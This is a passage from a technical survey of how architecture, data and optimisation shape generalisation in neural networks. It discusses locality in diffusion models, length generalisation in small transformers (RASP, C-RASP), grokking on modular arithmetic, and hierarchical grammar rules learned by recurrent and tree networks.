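Lukoianov and colleagues compared the Wiener filter with trained networks by measuring how much a slight change to each input pixel affects each output pixel. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar patterns of sensitivity, and both resembled the filter's. This is difficult to explain if convolution is what makes diffusion models local, since attention has no built-in locality. The similarity also fits the observation in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* that diffusion models with different architectures tend to generate similar images after training on the same data.

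On close-up pictures of faces, which are all centred and scaled alike, even the U-Net was not local. Its output at a pixel near one eye was sensitive to input pixels around the other, since people's two eyes usually match. The pattern of sensitivity also varied with position in the image.

Their most direct experiment changed the data and kept the architecture fixed. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour each time, so that the average image stayed the same. The pixels of the W now varied together, however far apart they were. When denoising a pixel at low noise levels, a U-Net trained on these images became sensitive to the whole W, whereas one trained on the original images used only a small neighbourhood. A convolutional network can therefore learn a non-local dependence if the training data contain one.

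Finally, they replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with ones calculated from the Wiener filter, and left out equivariance. For each output pixel, their formula considers only the input pixels to which the filter gives at least 2% of its largest weight. These are the average values of r² between several models and the images from a trained U-Net without attention:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | MNIST |
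|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| The same U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The patches calculated from the data did best, although nobody had fitted them to a network. Even the plain Wiener filter beat the square patches, which blurred facial features and erased eyes. This account is clearly better than Kamb and Ganguli's on the independent description test.

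The scores for square patches are far below those that Kamb and Ganguli reported. The two groups trained different networks, and Kamb and Ganguli left out normalisation layers, which can carry information across the whole image. They also reported medians instead of averages. The last row shows how much the formulas leave unexplained. On CIFAR-10 and especially on digits, a second U-Net predicts the first much better than any formula does.

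Lukoianov and colleagues also report that adding equivariance to their formula brought no improvement, possibly because they compared the formula with U-Nets. In Kamb and Ganguli's own results for U-Nets with ordinary borders, adding equivariance to locality raised the match by at most 0.03, and it lowered the match for faces. For the ResNet, it raised the match on digits from 0.82 to 0.94. Equivariance may therefore matter much more for some convolutional networks than for others.

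### Why the data are not enough

The training images alone cannot explain the local behaviour, because the ideal score is computed from the same images and depends on every pixel. A learner that found the ideal score would copy the training set, even if neighbouring pixels were strongly correlated. These correlations produce local behaviour only in a learner that relies mainly on them and ignores the finer details that identify individual training images. The Wiener filter is such a learner because it can only add up pixels with fixed weights. A neural network isn't restricted in this way, so something else must keep it close to the filter.

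Part of the answer, according to Lukoianov and colleagues, is that training at low noise hardly ever visits the regions around new images, because the noisy versions of a training image all lie close to it. The training error therefore barely constrains the network's output in those regions. In practice, networks keep most of a new image's broad structure and remove some noise, whereas the ideal score moves the image to the nearest training image. The data alone don't determine which of these happens, so an inductive bias must also play a role.

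The comparison with transformers suggests that this bias isn't specific to convolution. It could come from features that both architectures share, from the optimiser or from stopping training early. Lukoianov and colleagues describe the role of architecture more cautiously in their revised abstract. They write that it influences image quality, but that its main role is to "capture locality patterns inherent in the data". Their method also assumes that the pattern of sensitivity is the same for every input image, and it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. As we saw, sharp edges, which involve more than two pixels at once, made the filters local in Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected classifiers.

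Local methods also have limits. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* reports that local denoising can work early and late in generation but must fail during a short transition in between. Such a transition appeared in experiments on handwritten digits. A network that generates good digits must therefore be able to combine information from distant parts of the image during the transition, even if it is local for most of the process.

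### Locality as a cause

In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested the effect of the architecture more directly. She trained diffusion models on artificial scenes of one to three simple objects and gave each model the locations where objects should appear. She then had the models generate scenes with more objects than any training picture contained.

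All the models had the same basic architecture and were trained on the same pictures. They differed only in how they received the objects' locations. When a grid marked the position of every object, the model could place up to seven objects. When the grid marked only one randomly chosen object in each training picture, the model could place two. With a list of coordinates instead of a grid, it could place three. The successful model was local, in that each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby location labels. In the two failing models, each part also depended on distant labels.

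Bradley then built locality into the architecture of the failing models, so that they generated each part of the image using only nearby pixels and labels. With the same pictures and single-object labels, the limit rose from two objects to nine. For the model that received a list, it rose from three to nine. Each part of a local network receives much the same input from a scene with nine objects as from one with three, because there is still at most one object nearby.

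This is the clearest intervention test in the debate, and it shows that architectural locality can cause a kind of generalisation that training did not otherwise produce. But the first model became local without a local architecture. Bradley found that both models with grids depended mainly on nearby pixels even at high noise, unlike models trained on CIFAR-10, probably because the scenes contain several nearly independent objects rather than one central subject. The model that received a list learned from the same pictures but did not depend mainly on nearby pixels. So locality can come from the architecture, or a network can learn it when the pictures and labels make it useful. Bradley's theorem covers both cases because it concerns the function the network computes. Under the theorem, the correct score is local in both senses if and only if each label controls its own separate region of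 the picture, independently of the rest.

It is less clear how far this extends to large commercial models. Bradley examined SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model. Its output at a pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, particularly at low noise, but each word of the prompt influenced all parts of the picture almost equally. When her prompt placed a horse between a dog and a cat and specified which side each was on, SDXL rarely positioned all three animals correctly. She also found some evidence of a similar separation among the model's internal features, where animals, art styles and foods had partly distinct effects. Bradley regards these results as only suggestive.

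### How long training lasts

A U-Net trained for long enough on few enough images will start copying them. Marion and Wu kept the U-Net design fixed and varied the number of training images (2,048 to 16,384, from CIFAR-10), the size of the network (3 million to 201 million weights) and the optimiser settings.

The number of training steps before copying began was proportional to the number of images, as two earlier studies had found. With eight times as many images, copying took about eight times as long to begin. Marion and Wu conclude that diffusion models in practical use don't memorise largely because they have so many training images that nobody trains them long enough for copying to begin.

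This undermines a simple reading of Kamb and Ganguli's theory, in which convolution always makes memorisation impossible. Convolution does prevent memorisation when each output pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. But Marion and Wu's U-Nets had attention layers, and even without attention, each output pixel of a U-Net can depend on the whole image. Such networks first learn to use local information, and the length of training determines whether they go on to memorise images.

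The other settings affected both copying and quality:

| Change | Start of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Sooner | Better |
| Larger batches of images per step | Sooner, in proportion | Worse |
| Larger learning rate | Later, relative to the rate | Better |

Doubling the learning rate less than halved the time before the model began copying its training images. The effect of network size is the hardest to explain by capacity alone. A larger network's best images before copying began were closer to the real data than a smaller network's, whereas we would expect them to be worse if diffusion models generalised simply because they were too small to memorise.

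Fidelity didn't improve steadily, either. In a typical run, the generated images became more like real ones, then less, then more again. The same thing happened whether Marion and Wu compared the generated images with training or test images, so it wasn't ordinary overfitting. They could not explain it, and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

On the rival sources test, the optimiser and the amount of data clearly matter. Marion and Wu did not vary the architecture, because they thought different designs were too hard to compare fairly, so their results don't measure how much it contributes. They argue that researchers should now ask what a network learns before it starts copying, which Kamb and Ganguli try to answer with their formula.

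### Where locality and equivariance fall short

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi et al., 2026) extended the theory to images whose pixels take only a few values, such as two, four or eight. In uniform discrete diffusion, noise replaces some pixels with randomly chosen values, and the network must recover the originals. As in the original theory, the ideal solution memorises the training images, and locality and equivariance turn it into a comparison of patches.

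In the formula, each pixel where a training patch differs from the noisy patch divides the training patch's weight by a fixed factor. If pixels have two possible values and half of them are replaced at random, this factor is 3. If only a tenth are replaced, it is 19, so close matches count for much more.

Trained networks agreed closely with this formula for small neighbourhoods and less closely for larger ones. On CIFAR-10 images with eight values per pixel, the network and the formula gave the same most likely value 92% of the time with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, 89% with 5 by 5 and 82% with 7 by 7. Bechara and colleagues attribute this decline to a lack of training patches. With eight values per pixel, there are about 134 million possible 3 by 3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 by 7 patches. Their 5,000 training images contain roughly 5 million patches, so a noisy 7 by 7 patch rarely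 has a close match. The gap narrowed as they added training images. When matches are scarce, the network's output must depend on some other bias that the formula leaves out.

This problem is much worse in masked diffusion, which hides some pixels completely and leaves the others unchanged. Since the visible pixels are certain to be correct, the best local and equivariant solution uses only training patches that match all of them. If there are no such patches, this solution gives no answer, but trained networks still give one, and it is often sensible. Locality and equivariance can't explain this, because the networks satisfy both constraints and still depart from the best solution under them.

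Bechara and colleagues suggest that a network can't easily produce the extreme outputs that all-or-nothing matching requires, so it also gives some weight to patches that nearly match. They modelled this by reusing the formula for uniform diffusion, with an adjustable number for how quickly the weight falls with each difference. On CIFAR-10 images with eight values and neighbourhoods of 5 by 5 pixels, this reduced the divergence between formula and network from 4.20 to 0.11, where 0 means identical predictions. For digits with 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, exact matching was slightly better. All these comparisons used cases in which at least one training patch matched exactly, because exact matching makes no prediction otherwise.

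For masked diffusion, Bechara and colleagues had to fit the adjustable number to the trained network, a weakness it shares with Kamb and Ganguli's patch sizes. They expect the rate at which the weight falls to depend on the architecture and the training, whereas in uniform diffusion the noise level determines it. They found that the fitted formula doesn't always agree with what the network does.

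## Which algorithmic tasks small transformers generalise on

Kamb and Ganguli used facts about an architecture to predict individual images, while other researchers have tried to predict which tasks a network will generalise on. They mostly study algorithmic tasks, such as copying a string or adding two numbers, because an exact rule gives the right answer for every possible input. Nearly all the evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on a single task, so we can infer little from it directly about the strongest current AI systems.

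A common test is length generalisation, where a network is trained on short inputs and tested on longer ones. The network should succeed if it has learned the rule and fail if it has only learned tricks for short strings. Small transformers do well on some tasks and fail on others that look just as easy.

### A programming language for transformers

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. Some steps apply the same operation to every position separately. Others imitate attention: for each position, the program tests that position and all earlier ones against a yes-or-no condition, then averages the values at the positions that meet it. For example, a program can compute the share of *a*'s up to each position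 by selecting all of those positions and averaging 1 for each *a* and 0 for anything else. On the string *abaa* this gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. RASP has no loops because a transformer passes its input once through a fixed number of layers.

RASP also allows programs that a transformer could run but would probably never learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a restricted version, RASP-L, which uses only small whole numbers and limits what a program can do with positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first, or step to the next or previous one, but it can't halve a position or subtract one from another. A network that learns position signals for 20 places has no natural way to extend such arithmetic to 50.

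"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer trained until it fits its data will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must solve the task, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

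This is a preference for simplicity, measured in a language designed around the transformer. Ebtekar and colleagues pointed out that one can always invent a code that makes the favoured functions short. RASP-L is less open to that objection because most of its operations come from the transformer's architecture, although Zhou and colleagues concede that some of its restrictions may seem contrived.

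### Copying and parity

Suppose a transformer has to copy the string *c a d b* and has just written *a*. Because no symbol repeats, it can find the *a* in the original string and write the symbol after it, *d*. This takes two attention steps. In the first, every position records the symbol before it. In the second, the current position finds the position that recorded an *a* and copies that position's own symbol. Interpretability researchers call this an induction head, and it is easy to write in RASP-L.

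The method fails on a string like *a b a a b*, where *a* is followed sometimes by *b* and sometimes by *a*. To copy the fourth symbol, the network has to track its position in the copy and find the fourth symbol of the original. That requires the kind of arithmetic on positions that RASP-L forbids.

Parity is the task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go through the string and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, but this takes as many steps as there are symbols, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It could instead add up all the bits at once and check whether the total is odd. But attention computes averages, and the averages the transformer must tell apart get closer as the string grows. With 50 bits, 25 and 26 ones give averages of 0.50 and 0.52, while with 500 bits, 250 and 251 ones give 0.500 and 0.502.

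Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
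| Copy distinct symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copy strings made of two symbols | None found | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | None found | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |

Varied training data were also necessary. When every training sequence in the counting task had the same length, the network did not generalise to other lengths at all.

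Predictions about generalisation also depend on how simplicity is measured. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether 20 bits were all 1s. In training, the last five bits were always 1. In testing, any 0 was among the last five, and the transformer still got every answer right. Under a rival theory, transformers learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data. Such a polynomial would ignore the last five bits, since they never varied in training. In RASP-L, looking for a 0 anywhere takes one line, and ignoring the last five positions would take more code. Zhou and colleagues note that fully connected networks do not give the same result, so the architecture seems to matter.

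### Changing the format

The conjecture also suggests that a task with no short program can be made easier by rewriting its inputs or outputs so that it has one. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit with a letter and had the network write out its intermediate results. Given the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with labels *a* to *e*, it should write "+ *c* − *d* +". The first plus sign means that the count of 1s starts even. The network then finds the first 1, at *c*, and writes a minus sign for odd, then finds the next, at *d*, and switches back to plus. Each new symbol requires only one small step, because the network can read the current state from what it has already written.

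With this format, some networks trained on up to 30 bits had perfect accuracy on 50 bits, as did all networks trained on up to 40 bits.

For addition, they labelled the digits and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 becomes *a*5 *b*4 + *a*3 *b*7, with the answer *b*1 *a*9. Reversing the answer lets the network start with the units, as people do on paper, and work out each carry as it goes. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through the whole sum. With the answer in the usual order, networks failed on these long carries. A program for the usual order exists but is much longer, and networks could learn it when the training data included many more sums with long carries.

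Writing out intermediate steps does not always help. Finding the most frequent symbol already takes only a short program. Zhou and colleagues added steps to this task that would seem natural to a person but need a longer program, and the networks learned more slowly and generalised worse.

These results do well on the new prediction test because the theory predicted both improvements and a failure. The experiments changed the data and kept the architecture fixed, so they do not test the effect of changing the architecture. They show that a given architecture's success can depend heavily on how the task is written.

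The conjecture doesn't establish that training will find a program just because a transformer can easily represent it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together chaotically, so it may not learn a task easily even if a short RASP program solves it. The conjecture is also hard to apply strictly, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues think that finding the shortest program for a training set is probably intractable.

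### From a conjecture to a theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a fully defined language in which one can prove that no program exists for a task. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, adds and subtracts these counts, and checks which of two counts is larger. For example, it can recognise balanced brackets in strings of any length by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end. But no combination of such comparisons can determine whether a count is odd, so parity has no C-RASP program.

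Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner considers transformers that can read inputs of up to *n* symbols and keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to *n*/2 symbols. From these it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity, measured by a penalty on the number of layers, the size and precision of the weights, and position-based attention between distant symbols. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every *n* above some value, the learner picks a transformer that is right on all inputs of up to *n* symbols.

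The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms, however large *n* becomes. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

Real training, by contrast, uses only a sample of inputs, may not find the least complex solution, and doesn't apply this penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary random starting weights tend to keep the term for distant attention small. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the training inputs must be. It covers only transformers with no position signals or with a separate learned signal for each position, and many later models represent position differently. On the derivation test, then, generalisation follows from the architecture plus explicit assumptions, but some of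 those assumptions are false for the networks people train.

Huang and colleagues also prove that this theory's guarantee doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input, Bob has the second half, and Bob must work out what the transformer computes on his half. If the transformer uses position only in the limited ways the theorem allows, Alice needs to send him only about *C* log *N* bits, where *N* is the length of her half and *C* is a constant. But to copy an arbitrary string of *N* zeros and ones, Bob needs all *N* bits. For a million symbols, he needs a million bits, while *C* log *N* is only about 20 times *C*. For any fixed *C*, a long enough string needs more bits than Alice sends, so no such transformer can copy arbitrary strings of every length.

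The theory gives a weaker guarantee of failure on tasks outside it than of success on tasks it covers. On a task outside the theory, the learner must either keep increasing the complexity of its transformers or fail once the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs. It could still succeed on inputs twice as long as those in training, so whether real transformers fail on such tasks is mostly a question for experiments.

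### Testing the theorem

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably do not.

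One of the failures is surprising because the task looks trivial. The network must decide whether the last symbol other than *e* in a string of *a*s, *b*s and *e*s is a *b*, which only requires remembering the most recent *a* or *b*. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, do well on all 17 languages, so the data alone don't explain the transformers' failures.

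Changing how a transformer represents position also has the predicted effect. Suppose the strings contain only *a*'s and the network must recognise those of even length. A transformer with position signals can learn which positions are even and check the last one. C-RASP without position signals has no program for this task. Transformers can't handle ordinary parity with or without position signals, because it depends on the number of 1s in a string rather than the string's length.

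Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an efficient algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. With it, researchers don't have to search for a program, devise a proof for each language that none exists, or train a network. This is about as well as an explanation can do on the independent description test.

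The algorithm can distinguish languages that look almost identical. For example, one language consists of chains of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and another consists of chains of *ab* and *aabb*. Only the first has a C-RASP program, and small transformers generalised much better on it. One difference is that both blocks in the second language end in *b*, whereas those in the first end in different letters. Earlier theories of what transformers can compute did not explain the difference in results.

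Yang and colleagues then trained small models in the style of GPT-2, an early language model, on 125 regular languages. They trained the models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols on the others.

Yang and colleagues' main results come from their best runs. For each language, they chose the settings that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starts to get five that fitted the training lengths perfectly, and plotted the best of those five. This selection makes the failures more convincing, because even the best of many attempts did not generalise. The successes show that a transformer can learn the rule under good conditions, but an ordinary training run may be less reliable. The models also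 had no position signals, in line with the version of the theory Yang and colleagues were testing.

C-RASP has since become the standard tool for this kind of guarantee, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, so a string without repeats can't be longer than the number of symbols. An extension called C*-RASP allows the set to grow, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses it to derive similar guarantees, again for an idealised learner.

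Researchers have also changed the architecture to remove the limits. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs, which supplies the loop that RASP-L lacks. They generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives on tasks such as copying, parity and addition. This supports the view that the fixed number of steps was part of the problem. But the training method was also changed to use the number of steps each input needed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

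### Whether pretraining removes the limits

Before a large language model is asked to copy a string, it has already learned from enormous amounts of text, which might give it abilities that a small network trained from scratch lacks. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, model families from 2024, using models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 on each task with inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols.

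Besides copying, they used retrieval tasks, in which the model must find a given symbol in a string and return its neighbour. If the symbol occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or the last occurrence. C-RASP has a program for the first-occurrence version but not for the last-occurrence version.

| Task | C-RASP program? | Llama and Qwen, prompted with up to 50 symbols | GPT-2, fine-tuned and tested on longer inputs |
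|---|---|---|---|
| Copy distinct symbols | Yes | Good | Perfect |
| Copy with repeated symbols | No | Nearly perfect | Accuracy fell |
| Return the symbol after the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Return the symbol after the last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy fell |

The theory did not predict how well the prompted models performed. They were excellent at copying repeated symbols, for which there is no program, and poor at finding the first occurrence, for which there is one. The theory is about inputs longer than those in training, and 50 symbols is tiny compared with the texts these models learned from, so the results don't refute it. They do show that pretraining can matter more than architecture at input lengths seen in training.

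Pretraining also created an asymmetry that the architecture does not explain. The models were better at returning the symbol to the right of a given one than the symbol to its left, and better at copying forwards than backwards, although C-RASP treats both directions alike. The difference largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Veitsman and colleagues traced the asymmetry to attention heads that look up what came next, which were stronger in the pretrained models than those that look up what came before. Disabling the first kind ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the second kind did the reverse.

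To look for the predicted weakness in longer texts, they asked the prompted models to copy paragraphs of randomised filler Latin, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The mistakes almost always began at a token that also appeared elsewhere in the paragraph with a different token after it, as expected if the models rely on induction heads. But any method that copies by matching nearby text would have trouble in the same places, so this is weaker evidence for the theory than the fine-tuning results.

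Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not overcome the transformer's basic limits on length generalisation. Their fine-tuning results fit this conclusion exactly, but they fine-tuned only GPT-2, which is far smaller and older than the best systems of 2026. They acknowledge that the limits may not matter much for a model trained on texts longer than nearly all the inputs it will receive. A model can also avoid the problem by calling an ordinary program to do the copying.

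### Generalisation that arrives late

A transformer can also take a very long time to generalise to inputs of a familiar length. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113. If a small transformer trains on 30% of all pairs of numbers, it soon gets those pairs right but does badly on the rest for thousands of epochs. Then its accuracy on the rest rises quickly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and it is one of the patterns that the prime count was made up to explain.

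Earlier researchers found that the trained networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, usually on several circles at once. The networks add two numbers by adding their angles, and the result wraps around when the angle passes a full turn. This method uses only the direction of each vector, not its length.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, therefore stopped the network from using length by rescaling the vectors passing between the layers to length 1 at every step and limiting the size of the outputs. If the network had been using length to memorise training pairs, it should now find the circular solution sooner.

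As a control, he had networks combine two rearrangements of five objects, where the result depends on which rearrangement comes first. Starting from *ABC*, for example, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives *BCA*, while the reverse order gives *CAB*. Networks that learn this task don't use simple circles, so Yildirim expected no similar benefit.

These are the average numbers of epochs before the networks generalised, with ten random starts in each case and the same weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero:

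| Task | Ordinary network | Vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, low learning rate | 54,160 | 2,400 |
| Addition, higher learning rate | 7,800 | 1,560 |
| Multiplication | 28,220 | 2,320 |
| Combining rearrangements | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | Never within 100,000 epochs |

The multiplication figures are for reaching 95% accuracy. On both arithmetic tasks, accuracy on new pairs rose together with accuracy on the training pairs, so there was no separate period of memorising. On rearrangements, the altered networks fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near chance on the rest of the data.

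The control makes this a much better experiment, because fixing the length should have helped on both tasks if it simply made training more stable. Yildirim reasoned that if the benefit depended on the task, the change might delay or prevent generalisation on rearrangements, and the result fits that. However, the rearrangement task also needed a higher learning rate, and the two tasks differ in more than whether order matters. Yildirim does not claim that vectors of length 1 make the task impossible.

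Yildirim also replaced learned attention with a plain average over the input symbols. This suits addition, because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, and all ten networks generalised without the usual delay. On rearrangements, networks with averaged attention reached about 99% accuracy but learned no faster than ordinary ones.

The optimiser is a serious alternative to architecture as an explanation for these results. With the architecture unchanged, raising the learning rate cut the ordinary network's delay in generalising on addition to about a seventh. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, also found that networks generalised sooner with higher learning rates and with stronger weight decay.

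They also changed the architecture by moving layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the vectors inside a network. On modular addition, their transformers generalised fastest with normalisation just before the fully connected layers. Normalising the inputs to attention instead helped only slightly. When they normalised only the part of the input that determines where attention goes, the network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs, which was worse than using no normalisation.

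Normalisation before the fully connected layers probably helps for the same reason as Yildirim's change. Singh and colleagues found that a network without it depended heavily on the length of its vectors while it was memorising, and less so once it began to generalise. All the main versions ended up with the same kind of periodic solution, so the position of the normalisation explains how soon a transformer learns the rule for modular addition, but not which solution it reaches.

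### Architectures fitted to one task

If an architectural change can help with addition and ruin another task, a single design may not suit every task well. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by learning part of the architecture from data. They replaced the transformer's fixed nonlinear functions, including the one that turns comparisons into attention weights, with adjustable curves. They fitted the curves on held-out examples of one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch with different random starting weights.

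With small changes to these curves, the networks learned decimal addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times as fast as the standard transformer. On some tasks they also reached perfect accuracy on new inputs where the standard transformer did not, or did so much more reliably across random starts.

Training networks on each task with the curves fitted to each of the other tasks removed most of the benefit, except between closely related tasks such as adding numbers written forwards and backwards. Many of these networks did worse than a standard transformer.

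Teney and colleagues tested copying on strings of repeated symbols, where C-RASP predicts failure. A standard transformer trained on lengths of 2 to 10 failed completely on longer strings. ALiBi, which makes attention weaken with distance, helped somewhat. Fitting the curves to an ALiBi transformer helped further but still did not solve the task. Teney and colleagues used strings of up to 15 symbols to find these curves, then tested on 16 to 20. Some information about longer strings therefore reached the network through its architecture, even though its weights were trained only on short ones.

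It would be circular to fit an architecture to a task and then say that it works because its bias suits the task. The experiment avoids this by freezing the curves and testing them with new starting weights and on other tasks. But the search produced the curves, and nobody has derived from their shapes why one suits addition and another suits copying. RASP explains less about speed but gives a reason for its predictions.

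On English text and computer code, the improvements over a standard transformer were smaller and transferred much better between datasets. The standard design therefore seems closer to a good compromise for language than for arithmetic. Teney and colleagues did not try fitting one set of curves to several algorithmic tasks at once, so a single architecture might still do well on many of them.

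## Grammatical rules learned from ambiguous sentences

Small transformers fail on some algorithmic tasks because they can't represent the rule well. With grammar, the difficulty is often that the training sentences fit two rules, and a network could learn either. Linguists have argued since the 1960s about how children choose between such rules, and researchers have used one of the linguists' standard examples to test neural networks.

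### Which verb moves to the front

To turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, English speakers move an auxiliary verb such as "do" or "can" to the front. A learner could move the first auxiliary in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules usually give the same question, but they disagree when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
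|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak. | Do the newts see my yak? | Do the newts see my yak? |
| The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |

Moving the first auxiliary is a linear rule because it depends only on word order, while moving the main auxiliary is a hierarchical rule because it depends on how the words group into phrases. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate preference for hierarchical rules, because they learn this one despite hardly ever hearing questions that distinguish the two rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, though some dispute that such questions are so rare.

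Researchers train a network only on questions where the two rules agree, then test it on questions where they disagree. The training set also contains statements that the network must copy, and a marker at the end of each input indicates which task to do. Some of these statements have a clause inside the subject, so the network has at least seen sentences like the one about the flightless newts.

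### Building in the tree

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used this method on recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. They compared three kinds of recurrent unit, the simple unit, the GRU and the LSTM. They also varied attention, which lets a network look back at the whole input as it writes each word. Location-based attention chooses where to look without checking what is there, and content-based attention checks first. They trained each combination from 100 random starts. These are the median shares of test questions that began with the main auxiliary:

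| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Only two of the eight usable combinations favoured the hierarchical rule. Content-based attention made simple units more hierarchical than location-based attention did, but it made GRUs less hierarchical. Networks with simple units and content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%, depending on their random start.

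One difference between GRUs and LSTMs may arise because a GRU keeps the numbers in its stored state between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM lets some of them grow. Letting them grow makes it easier to count words, and so perhaps to follow a rule about position. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's numbers, its score with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. So a small architectural change with no obvious connection to grammar can greatly affect which rule a network learns.

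A network might also move the right auxiliary for reasons unrelated to sentence structure, such as a bias toward common word sequences. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues had networks change past-tense sentences to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "swim". Every recurrent network that learned the task made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including the two kinds that had favoured the hierarchical rule for questions. Those two kinds therefore don't have a general bias toward hierarchical rules.

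McCoy and colleagues then built networks whose connections followed the grammatical structure of each sentence. Such a network combines "my" and "yak" into a phrase, combines that phrase with its neighbour, and continues until it has a single list of numbers for the whole sentence. It produces the output by reversing the process. To separate the effect of the tree-shaped layout from that of the grammatical information, they also gave some tree networks the wrong trees, which always branched to the right, and gave some ordinary GRUs the correct structure as brackets in the text:

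| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, plain text | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, text with correct brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Only tree networks with correct trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. They could also learn the linear rule perfectly when the training questions required it, so the architecture created a preference for the hierarchical rule without ruling out the linear one. This is a strong result on the intervention test. But someone had to supply the correct tree for every sentence, and because the tree already shows which verb belongs to the main clause, the network was given part of the solution.

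An architecture can also fail to favour hierarchy even when it was designed to. The ON-LSTM, a modified LSTM meant to infer tree structures on its own, scored 5% on both tasks.

### Counting letters

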